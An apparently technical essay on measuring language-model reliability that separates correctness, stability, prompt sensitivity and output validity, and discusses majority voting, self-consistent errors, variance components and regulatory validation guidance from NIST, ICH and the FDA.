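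Systems with the same average accuracy can also spread their errors differently. Each system answered 12 requests about each of 30 contracts, with three runs in each of four formats. Qwen 3.5 9B and Jev, a system designed for structured choices, both averaged about 79% correct, but Jev was right all 12 times on 23 contracts and Qwen on 18.

As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that always fails on the same tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. A laboratory could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it couldn't do this with the second. The accuracy score correctly measures correctness, but readers confuse the four properties when they assume that a good score for one covers the others.

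### The same words have different meanings

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests models on 100 short puzzles, such as whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to have a boat repaired. It defines "consistency", also called "reliability", as the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all ten runs. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times therefore counts as inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had an accuracy of 80.3% and a consistency of 74.0%. Under this definition, consistency can never exceed accuracy, because a question counts towards it only if the model answers it correctly in every run.

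Tang's published numbers suggest three runs per question, not ten. Each category has five questions, so ten runs would produce 50 answers, and accuracy could change only in steps of 2 percentage points. Tang reports changes of 13.3 and 26.7 points, which fit 15 answers, and a total of 300 responses per model for the 100 questions. A model is more likely to get a question right three times in a row than ten, so consistency over ten runs would probably be lower.

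Other authors use "consistency" for agreement, but they don't all compare the same things. Hariprasad compares answers to five styles of prompt, and *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Australian clinical policy, compares answers to paraphrases. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) compares the meanings of ten answers to one prompt. In one example, Claude 4.7 wrote in one run that HTTPS provides encryption and confirms the website's domain, and in another run that it provides only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 for quality, so the quality score didn't reveal the contradiction.

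Terms that suggest correctness can also refer to agreement. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how consistently 20 runs give the same answer and calls the result "Most Frequent Answer Accuracy". By contrast, Levinson and Feldman's *From Performance to Purpose* (2026) proposes a classification of evaluation measures that places accuracy under "task validity" and robustness to rewording under "stability".

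| Source | Term | What it measures | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Consistency (reliability) | Share of questions the model gets right in every run | Correctness and stability combined |
| Hariprasad | Consistency | Share of five prompt styles that get the most common answer | Prompt sensitivity |
| *AusClinBench* | Answer consistency | Agreement between paraphrases | Prompt sensitivity |
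| *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* | Consistency | Whether ten runs support each other in meaning | Stability |
| *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* | Most Frequent Answer Accuracy | How consistently 20 runs give the same answer | Stability |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Answer consistency | Same answer in all 12 requests, across four formats | Stability and prompt sensitivity combined |
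| Mehta | Consistent task | At most two different sequences of actions in ten runs | Stability of the method, not of the answer |
| Wasif and colleagues | Reliability | Same label for identical symbols within one answer | None of the four |
| Wasif and colleagues | Validity | Share of symbols with the right label | Correctness |
| Levinson and Feldman | Task validity | Accuracy, completeness and timeliness | Mainly correctness |
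| Levinson and Feldman | Stability | Reproducibility, robustness to rewording, and expression of confidence | Stability, prompt sensitivity and more |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Reliability | Consistency, robustness and predictability, but not accuracy | Stability, prompt sensitivity and more |

These differences can give the same agent opposite scores. An agent that fails every task in every run scores 0 on Tang's "consistency" but a perfect 1 on the "outcome consistency" that forms part of Rabanser and colleagues' reliability score. A reader who knows only that a model is "highly consistent" therefore can't tell whether it is usually right.

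### When a majority vote helps

If a question has two possible answers and each run is independently right with probability p, a majority of n runs (with n odd) is right with probability

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs are right. With three runs and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time.

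| Runs in the vote | Right in 60% of runs | Right in 40% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

*Odds Law* (2026) connects this split at one half to Condorcet's jury theorem about groups of voters. With more than two options, the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong answer, even if it lacks a majority. If a model names the right gene in 40% of runs and three wrong genes in 20% each, enough votes will select the right gene. If one wrong gene appears in 45% of runs, more votes will select that gene instead.

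The probability has to hold for the question at hand, and an average over many questions can mislead. Suppose a model is right in 90% of runs on half of a set of two-option questions and in 30% of runs on the other half. A majority vote over nine runs gets almost all of the first half right but only 10% of the second, so voting lowers the model's average accuracy from 60% to 55%. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes a related problem with groups of models, where the theorem's guarantee fails if the voters' errors are correlated.

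Real answers can divide in the same way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-OSS-120B repeatedly judged whether coding agents' work met each item on a checklist. On 19.8% of the items, it was right in fewer than half of nine runs. A single verdict on these items was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority vote across the nine runs was never right. The zero was inevitable, because these items were selected for being judged wrongly in most of the same nine runs. The 10.5% is more informative, because it means the model was rarely undecided about these items and was wrong in nearly every run.

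### Evidence that agreement goes with correctness

In a well-calibrated model, an answer that appears in 80% of runs is right about 80% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found roughly this relation in base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Training a model to follow instructions can break the relation, and so can letting it reason step by step. On school mathematics problems, for example, the most common answer was almost always right even when it was only slightly more common than the alternatives, so low agreement was not a sign of error.

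Agreement was also informative for most of the agents in Mehta's study, which ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. The table shows the results of taking a majority vote over three runs, and of answering only if all three runs agreed.

| Model | One run right | Vote of three right | Right when all three agree | Questions answered under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
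| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting hardly improved accuracy, but for three of the models, unanimous answers were 6 to 14 points more accurate than single runs. A vote gives an answer even when the runs disagree, while the unanimity rule leaves those questions for someone else to answer. For these three models, the rule left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. For Gemini 3 Pro, it left 35% unanswered and raised accuracy by about one point.

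Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models on 93 further contracts. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 92% of the time when it gave the same answer to all 12 requests, compared with 85% overall. For Jev, the figures were 80% and 75%. A vote of three changed accuracy by about one point at most, and sometimes lowered it.

Agreement helped to identify the more trustworthy answers of one system, but using it to compare the two systems would have been misleading. Jev gave unanimous answers on more contracts than Sonnet (84 against 76), but it was not the more accurate system, and fewer of its unanimous answers were right (67 against 70).

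### Answers that are wrong in every run

In Hariprasad's study, one model's agreement with itself was no evidence that it was correct. Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, answered 200 questions based on the US medical licensing exam in five prompt styles, including plain language and a request to answer as a doctor. It gave the same answer in every style on 127 questions, but 77 of those answers were wrong. So 39% of its unanimous answers were right, about the same as its 40% accuracy on the full set.

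Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 may have inherited fixed habits, such as a preference for certain answer positions, from the larger model it learned to imitate. A model that always chose option B would be unanimous on every question. Shuffling the options would test this explanation, but the explanation can't account for everything, because 39% accuracy is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

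Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested whether such errors disappear as models grow. They called an error self-consistent if the answer at a temperature of 0 was wrong and 15 further answers at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between runs became much less common with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes but repeated a larger share of them every time.

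Tan and colleagues also tried to detect the errors by measuring how much the sampled answers differed in meaning. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because the method relies on disagreement between answers and self-consistent errors were chosen for having none. The trend with model size is the more important finding, though these models are now old.

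Current models still make errors of this kind. GPT-6 Astra gave the same wrong label all 12 times for six of the 30 contracts in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' first set. But a label counted as wrong if it differed from the benchmark's existing label, and nobody rechecked those labels for the study. When a strong model disagrees with a reference every time, the reference may well be faulty, as with the physics problems that specialists had to correct.

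### Hard questions

Repeated errors are most common on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. Qwen 2.5 7B was right on only 52.5% of the questions where its runs agreed most, and Llama 3 8B on only 28.6%. Llama did better on the questions where its runs agreed least.

Majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. But average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy improved a lot on a minority of questions. The share of questions harmed makes the harm look larger than it was, because a question counted as harmed even if the chance of a right answer fell only from 5% in a single run to zero with voting.

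In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined why wrong runs agree by simulating runs that were independent except that each question had its own popular wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on a multiple-choice science test and 59% to 78% on open-ended competition mathematics. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. So runs may agree on a wrong answer simply because the question has one especially attractive wrong answer. The simulation doesn't explain what makes that answer attractive.

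Mehta's results on hard questions are weaker evidence against relying on consistency than they first appear. The automatic scorer marked the answer wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where an agent behaved consistently on a hard question. But an agent counted as consistent if it used at most two different sequences of searches and other actions, so its answers could still differ. Mehta had also defined a hard question as one where the four models averaged below 40% correct, so most answers were bound to be wrong.

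The scorer also wrongly rejected about 30% of the 52 answers, which were correct but written differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 actual errors, or roughly 60% of the 61 cases. With more lenient scoring, consistent cases were 9 to 16 points more accurate than inconsistent ones for all four models. Agreement was still informative on these questions, but a consistent agent was more likely to be wrong than right.

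### An eye chart with one answer for everything

Wasif and colleagues gave four commercial models eye charts made up of 61 Es, each pointing in one of four directions. On four of the charts, every E pointed the same way. Gemini, in its faster mode, gave every letter the same label in 96% of trials with these charts, but its overall accuracy was only 43%.

The 96% is agreement within one answer, not between runs, and the 43% also includes charts with mixed directions. The contrast is even greater on the charts with a single direction. Gemini labelled at least 88% of the letters correctly when they pointed right, but only 11% when they pointed left, 1.4% when down and none when up. If the four charts count equally, its accuracy was between 25% and 28%. A program that always answered "right" would be perfectly consistent and get 25%.

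Comparing models with each other worked much better. Wasif and colleagues took the most common label for each letter across all the models and modes, and measured how often each model in each mode agreed with it. This agreement had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. The correlation is somewhat too high because each model's own labels were counted when finding the most common one. The method also depends on the most common label being right, which it was on most of these charts.

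Different models can share mistakes too. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeatedly made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But Zhang, Tang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. The two figures are compatible because the second counts only questions that both models got wrong. A second model will often expose an error that repeated runs miss, but its agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

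### When agreement is informative

How much agreement reveals depends on two ratios:

odds that a repeated answer is right = (right answers / wrong answers) × (share of right answers that repeat / share of wrong answers that repeat)

The first ratio describes how easy the questions are for the model. Suppose 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones repeat in every run. If the model is right on 60% of the questions, the odds that a repeated answer is right are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, a probability of 93%. On harder questions, where the model is right only 10% of the time, the odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, so a repeated answer is as likely to be wrong as right.

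The second ratio shows whether errors vary between runs. If wrong answers repeat as often as right ones, it equals 1 and agreement adds no evidence that an answer is correct, however easy the questions are. Gemma 2's ratio was close to 1, since it was unanimous on 50 of the 80 questions it got right (63%) and 77 of the 120 it got wrong (64%). A temperature of 0 moves any model's ratio towards 1, because almost every answer then repeats, as in Riasat's experiment. Sampling at a higher temperature helps, but won't expose an error the model makes with high probability.

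Neither ratio can be calculated without a reference. The biologist could get one from earlier experiments in which follow-up work has shown which genes were real. The next step would be to run the model several times on each experiment's table and count how often the genes that appeared in every list were real. If 59 such genes, each from a different table, all proved real, an error rate above 5% would be unlikely.

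That result would apply only to the same model, a similar prompt and similar tables. On the same 200 questions, when three runs matched, GPT-5 was right 88% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 73%. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that the AUROC of agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.85, so a laboratory that changes its model or its type of question needs to check again how well agreement predicts correctness.

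## Measuring all four in one study

To find out how well agreement predicts correctness, a laboratory needs repeated runs and a reference for the same inputs. If it also rewords the prompt and looks up every item the model returns, it can measure all four properties in the same study.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, the model answers every prompt on every item several times. For the biologist, an item is one table of genes. The study has five steps:

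1. Collect items like those the model will receive in use, including some for which the correct answer is an empty list.
2. Write several prompts that ask the same thing, and have people confirm that they are equivalent before the first run.
3. Run every prompt on every item at least twice. Send the requests in random order, so that a change in the company's software halfway through doesn't affect only one of the prompts.
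4. Check every output against the list of permitted items, and record the result before removing or repairing anything.
5. Obtain a reference for every item or, if that costs too much, for a random sample. Picking the items on which runs disagreed would reveal little about errors that the model repeats every time.

Each property then comes from a different comparison within the same set of outputs.

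| Comparison | Property |
|---|---|
| Two runs of one prompt on one item | Stability |
| Runs of two equivalent prompts on one item | Prompt sensitivity |
| An output and the list of permitted items | Output validity |
| An output and the reference | Correctness |

One more prompt that changes the request would also test responsiveness.

The study has to test every prompt on every item because items differ in difficulty. If it tested prompt A on 20 easy tables and prompt B on 20 hard ones, a difference in correctness could come from the tables rather than the prompts.

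With 40 tables, four prompts and five runs, the study produces 800 outputs, but these are not independent. Suppose the model gets 80% of the tables right in every output and the other 20% wrong in every output. The 95% margin of error on its accuracy is then about 12 percentage points, and only more tables can reduce it.

### A worked example

In this example, the reference for one table is {g1, g2, g3, g4}. The model answers each of two equivalent prompts three times, and x is an identifier that isn't in the table.

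| Run | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g1, g2, g3, g5 | g1, g2, g3, g5 |
| 2 | g1, g2, g3, g5 | g1, g2, g3, g5 |
| 3 | g1, g2, g3, g5 | g1, g2, x, g5 |

The usual list and the reference contain five different genes between them and share three, so their Jaccard index is 3/5 = 0.60. The odd list and the reference share two genes out of six, which gives 0.33. The odd list and the usual list share three out of five, which gives 0.60.

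| Score | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 1.00 | (1 + 0.60 + 0.60)/3 = 0.73 |
| Correctness | 0.60 | (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.33)/3 = 0.51 |
| Output validity | 12/12 | 11/12 |

For cross-prompt agreement, each run of A is compared with each run of B. Six of the nine pairs match exactly and three score 0.60, so the mean is 0.87. Interpreting this mean requires comparing it with the agreement within each prompt, which averages (1.00 + 0.73)/2 = 0.87. Runs of different prompts agree as well as runs of the same prompt, so there is no sign of a wording effect beyond run-to-run noise.

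But this is weak evidence that the wording has no effect. When only one run out of six differs from the rest, the two averages are always equal, whichever prompt produced it. Even if all three runs of A had returned one list and all three runs of B another, the difference could be due to chance. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them separate the lists completely, so chance alone would produce this pattern 10% of the time. With four runs per prompt, the figure drops to 3% (2 in 70). A study can also combine the evidence from many tables, which is usually more useful than adding runs to one.

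Deleting x before making the comparisons would raise prompt B's stability from 0.73 to 0.83 and its correctness from 0.51 to 0.53, even though the model performed no better. The validity check therefore has to come before any cleaning.

All six runs incorrectly include g5 and omit g4, so comparing runs or prompts could not have revealed either mistake.

### Variance components

A study with many items can also measure how much of the variation in its scores comes from the items, the prompts and the runs. Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, does this by treating each score as a sum. If a model rates essays, for example, a single rating is made up of:

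- the average of all ratings
- the effect of the essay, since some essays are better than others
- the effect of the prompt, since some wordings lead to higher ratings for every essay
- an interaction, since a wording may raise the ratings of some essays and lower those of others
- whatever differs between runs of the same prompt on the same essay.

The variance of each effect is called a variance component. If the effects are independent, the components add up to the total variance.

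Researchers estimate the components by subtraction. Suppose a model rates one essay five times with each of four prompts. Ratings from the same prompt have a variance of 0.25, and the four prompts' averages have a variance of 0.15. Because each average covers five runs, run noise accounts for 0.25/5 = 0.05 of that 0.15, and the prompts account for the other 0.10. Separating a prompt's general effect from its interaction with this essay would take more essays.

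Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a larger example with simulated data, in which 120 learners of English each write to a professor to request more time. Three models rate how appropriate each request is, from 0 to 5, using four versions of the same instructions and five runs of each version, for a total of 7,200 ratings.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
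|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompts | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Models | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Request × prompt | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Request × model | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Prompt × model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Request × prompt × model | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Runs and anything unexplained | 0.108 | 6.7% |

If the ratings will only rank the requests, a prompt that raises every rating equally does no harm. The errors that matter are those that change the order, which are the three interactions involving requests and the run noise. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the remaining variance that comes from real differences between requests:

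G = σ²(requests) / [σ²(requests) + σ²(errors that change the order)]

For one prompt, one model and one run, G is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74. Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs of a single prompt and model was higher, at 0.91 to 0.94, because anything that stays the same from run to run counts as agreement, including the quirks of that prompt or model.

Averaging several ratings divides each error by the number of prompts, models or runs it depends on. Kishore uses this to predict G for other designs.

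| Prompts | Models | Runs | Ratings per request | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Four ratings from two prompts and two models are better than five from the same prompt and model. With one prompt and one model, even unlimited runs could raise G only to 1.089/1.367 = 0.80.

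The right coefficient depends on the claim. With four prompts, three models and one run, G is 0.93 for a claim about capable models in general and 0.98 for a claim about these three models only. The general claim rests on only three models, which are too few to show how much models vary, so the 95% confidence interval for the model component runs from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for prompts is also wide, and Kishore recommends six to ten checked wordings.

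A high G doesn't make the ratings correct. Kishore built a preference for longer requests into the simulated models, and neither the coefficients nor the usual measures of agreement with human raters revealed it. The average rating from four prompts and three models still correlated at 0.88 with the average human rating. Only a direct comparison with length showed that the models gave an extra 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. Because all the models shared this bias, its effect counted as a real difference between requests and raised G.

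### Why more runs cannot remove an error caused by the prompt

Suppose a laboratory wants to know a model's average accuracy over all reasonable wordings of a request. It tests V prompts with R runs each on a fixed set of items. The variance of its estimate is

Var(estimate) = σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(run)/(V × R)

R appears only in the run term, so adding runs reduces only that term. If a wording lowers accuracy by 2 points, it does so in every run, and averaging a hundred runs makes the estimate more precise but still 2 points too low.

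Suppose the standard deviation is 2 percentage points between prompts and 3 between runs, so the variances are 4 and 9. The laboratory can run the whole set of items 12 times.

| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 12 runs | 4 + 9/12 = 4.75 | 2.2 points |
| 4 prompts, 3 runs each | 4/4 + 9/12 = 1.75 | 1.3 points |
| 12 prompts, 1 run each | 4/12 + 9/12 = 1.08 | 1.0 point |
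| 1 prompt, unlimited runs | 4 | 2.0 points |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* extends the formula to items and to model judges. Adding items doesn't shrink the prompt term either, but it narrows the usual confidence interval. With one prompt and one judge, a larger benchmark can therefore make the interval more likely to miss the true value. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

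The choice of judge can matter more than the wording of the prompt. In the safety application, three judges decided whether 141 responses from four models were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and wording by itself for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% came from the interaction between wording and judge, which means rewording affected the judges differently. Those effects largely cancelled out across the three judges, but they wouldn't for a laboratory with only one.

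Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would reduce it by only about another 5% and cost 120 times as much as using one of each.

On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so extra money was best spent on more questions. Asking each question three times instead made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as it was under a plan based on the variance components. A small pilot study can show a laboratory where most of its own variance comes from.

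This advice is for estimating an average. A study of stability or prompt sensitivity still needs repeated runs.

### A rival division: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues divide the subject differently, into four dimensions of reliability taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They apply these to AI agents, which are models that use tools and act in several steps. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its success, and safety is how much harm its failures do.

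Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each task, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for broken rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity.

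For outcome consistency, they use

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.20, not 0, because chance moves its share of successes in five runs away from one half. With ten runs it would average 0.10, so scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable.

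Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and gave confidence ratings closer to their actual success rates, but outcome consistency remained low. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but some did noticeably worse when the task was merely rephrased.

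The consistency formula may explain part of the gap between accuracy and reliability. If an agent goes from failing a task every time to succeeding half the time, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 towards 0. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Smaller models may also score well on consistency because they fail some tasks every time.

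Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a good enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that is always right would be reliable, but reply that current agents are far from always right.

The two schemes overlap less than their names suggest.

| What a user might want to know | Riasat's four properties | Rabanser and colleagues |
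|---|---|---|
| Does the answer repeat? | Stability | Outcome consistency, but only for success or failure |
| Do the method and cost repeat? | Not covered | Trajectory and resource consistency |
| Is the answer right? | Correctness | Accuracy, reported separately from reliability |
| Does rewording matter? | Prompt sensitivity | Prompt robustness, but only for average accuracy |
| Do tool failures or new data formats matter? | Not covered | Fault and environment robustness |
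| Is everything in the answer permitted? | Output validity | No separate score |
| Does the model know when it is likely to fail? | Not covered | Predictability |
| How much harm do failures do? | Not covered | Safety |

Prompt robustness is the accuracy on paraphrases divided by the accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. An agent whose answers change on many tasks can therefore get a perfect score if it gains as many correct answers as it loses. On GAIA, invented information counts as a rule violation and a language model has to detect it, whereas checking a gene list takes only a lookup.

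Riasat's scheme leaves out more of what matters for agents. An agent can issue a wrong refund by itself, whereas a wrong list of genes has no effect until someone acts on it. Neither scheme scores responsiveness, so an agent that ignored a real change in its instructions could still score well on both.

Errors in a benchmark also affect some scores more than others. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the 26 checked tasks with results on all 50. Predictability was better on the checked tasks for almost every agent, because a faulty answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Consistency was not reliably better on the checked tasks.

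### Whether to combine the properties in one score

A single number makes it easy to rank many models or track them over time. Rabanser and colleagues calculate one by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weights, and suggest users change the weights to suit their purpose.

They leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

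Suppose an agent does the worst possible harm in 1% of its tasks and breaks no rules in the rest. Its safety score is 0.99. If its other three scores are all 0.80, the average of the four is 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an agent that has the same three scores and never does harm. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a condition that an agent has to meet.

Even the safety score alone can hide the difference. An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of its tasks also scores 0.99. Anyone using the score needs to know how often the most severe violations occur.

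Averaging Riasat's four properties would be worse, because it could rank a useless program above a mostly correct model. The program that always prints the same 20 wrong genes would score 0 for correctness and 1 for the other three properties, an average of 0.75. A model that gets 16 of the 20 genes right in every run, though not always the same 16, would have a correctness of 16/24 = 0.67. If any two of its lists shared 15 genes, its stability and cross-prompt agreement would both be 15/25 = 0.60. With an output validity of 1.00, its average would be 0.72.

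Multiplying the four scores would be an improvement because it would give the program 0, but it would still count some faults more than once. In the worked example, one odd run lowered prompt B's stability, correctness and output validity.

If a laboratory needs a single number, a better choice is the share of items that the model gets right in every run under every wording. This number is easy to interpret, and a consistently wrong answer can't raise it. It doesn't show why a model failed, so the laboratory still needs the four separate scores to decide what to fix. Comparing models on this number also requires using the same number of runs and wordings for each.

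### What official guidance recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March. The document still appears to be a draft, since the updates NIST listed in early December 2026 included no final version.

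NIST's draft discusses prompt sensitivity and treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the team behind the reliability study, argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. It also recommends testing reworded prompts systematically and reporting how much results vary between runs on each task.

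NIST's companion report on statistical analysis, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. An estimate of accuracy on all similar questions needs a wider confidence interval, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the benchmark's questions but not for all similar questions.

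NIST's *New Report* also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. It gives the example of two sets of reasoning problems, on each of which a group of models averaged about 83% accuracy. On word problems about small tables, results varied less between runs but more between questions. The models were less stable on problems about whether an argument is logically valid, where results varied more between runs and less between questions.

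*Best Practice*, completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance from institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends running each item several times and warns that outputs can vary even at a temperature of 0. It also advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, explain why the benchmark measures it, check automatic scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, and report the uncertainty of their results. It does not cover tests of agents, for which it refers readers to Rabanser and colleagues, among others.

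The network discusses rewording mainly as a way to get a model's best performance. It advises evaluators to test prompts on one part of the data and report results from another, so that they don't choose a prompt that happens to suit the test questions. This gives a fairer estimate of what the model can do with a good prompt, but it doesn't show how much the answers would change if a user worded the request differently. To measure that sensitivity, a laboratory would still need several equivalent prompts.

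## Which combinations matter for which scientific decisions

Few laboratories have the resources to measure all four properties for every task, so they need a way to decide which ones matter. Chemists who test medicines face a similar problem, because their methods can be repeatable but inaccurate, or accurate only until the temperature changes. An international guideline lists the properties they have to demonstrate for each kind of test.

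### How chemists choose what to test

*ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) is the European Medicines Agency's edition of a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. It took effect in June 2024. An identity test establishes which substance a sample contains. An impurity test measures the amount of a contaminant or only checks that it is below a limit. An assay measures the content or potency of the active ingredient. The table shows what a laboratory normally has to demonstrate for each.

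| Property | Identity | Impurity, amount | Impurity, limit only | Assay (content or potency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Precision | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct response across the range of amounts | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Smallest amount the method can handle | No | Smallest it can measure | Smallest it can detect | No |

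Accuracy is closeness to a known value, and precision is agreement between repeated measurements. A specific method responds to the substance being measured and not to others in the sample. A robust method gives the same result despite small changes in procedure, such as a slightly more acidic solvent. The table omits robustness because laboratories usually examine it earlier, while developing the method.

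No column requires precision without accuracy. An identity test requires neither, but it still has to give correct answers. The laboratory demonstrates specificity by running the test on the substance itself, on samples without it and on closely related substances, knowing in advance what each sample contains. So every kind of test has to agree with known answers in some form.

Accuracy corresponds closely to correctness, and precision to stability. Robustness resembles low prompt sensitivity, but a chemist can keep a solvent's acidity constant, while users will continue to word their prompts differently.

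Specificity is closer to responsiveness and construct validity than to output validity, because it shows that the result depends on what the test is meant to measure. A chemical test that mistakes one substance for a similar one is like a model that returns TP63 when the answer is TP73 and both genes are in the table, so its answer is permitted but wrong. Output validity has no real counterpart in the guideline, since an instrument built to measure paracetamol can't report a substance that doesn't exist.

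### How the stakes determine the amount of evidence

The ICH table links the choice of properties to the kind of measurement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also considers what happens if the result is wrong. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, meaning the model's specific role in answering a specific question.

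The draft sets out seven steps for a company: to define the question, define the context of use, assess the risk, plan how to establish credibility, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. IntuitionLabs, a software company, summarises the risk as a combination of the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. The biologist's model has less influence if it is one of three sources of candidate genes than if it chooses all 20 alone.

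The document was still a non-binding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the departure of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had made the pace of its AI policy uncertain. The FDA and its European counterpart have agreed on ten short principles, set out in the FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026), which repeat that validation should match the context of use and the risk.

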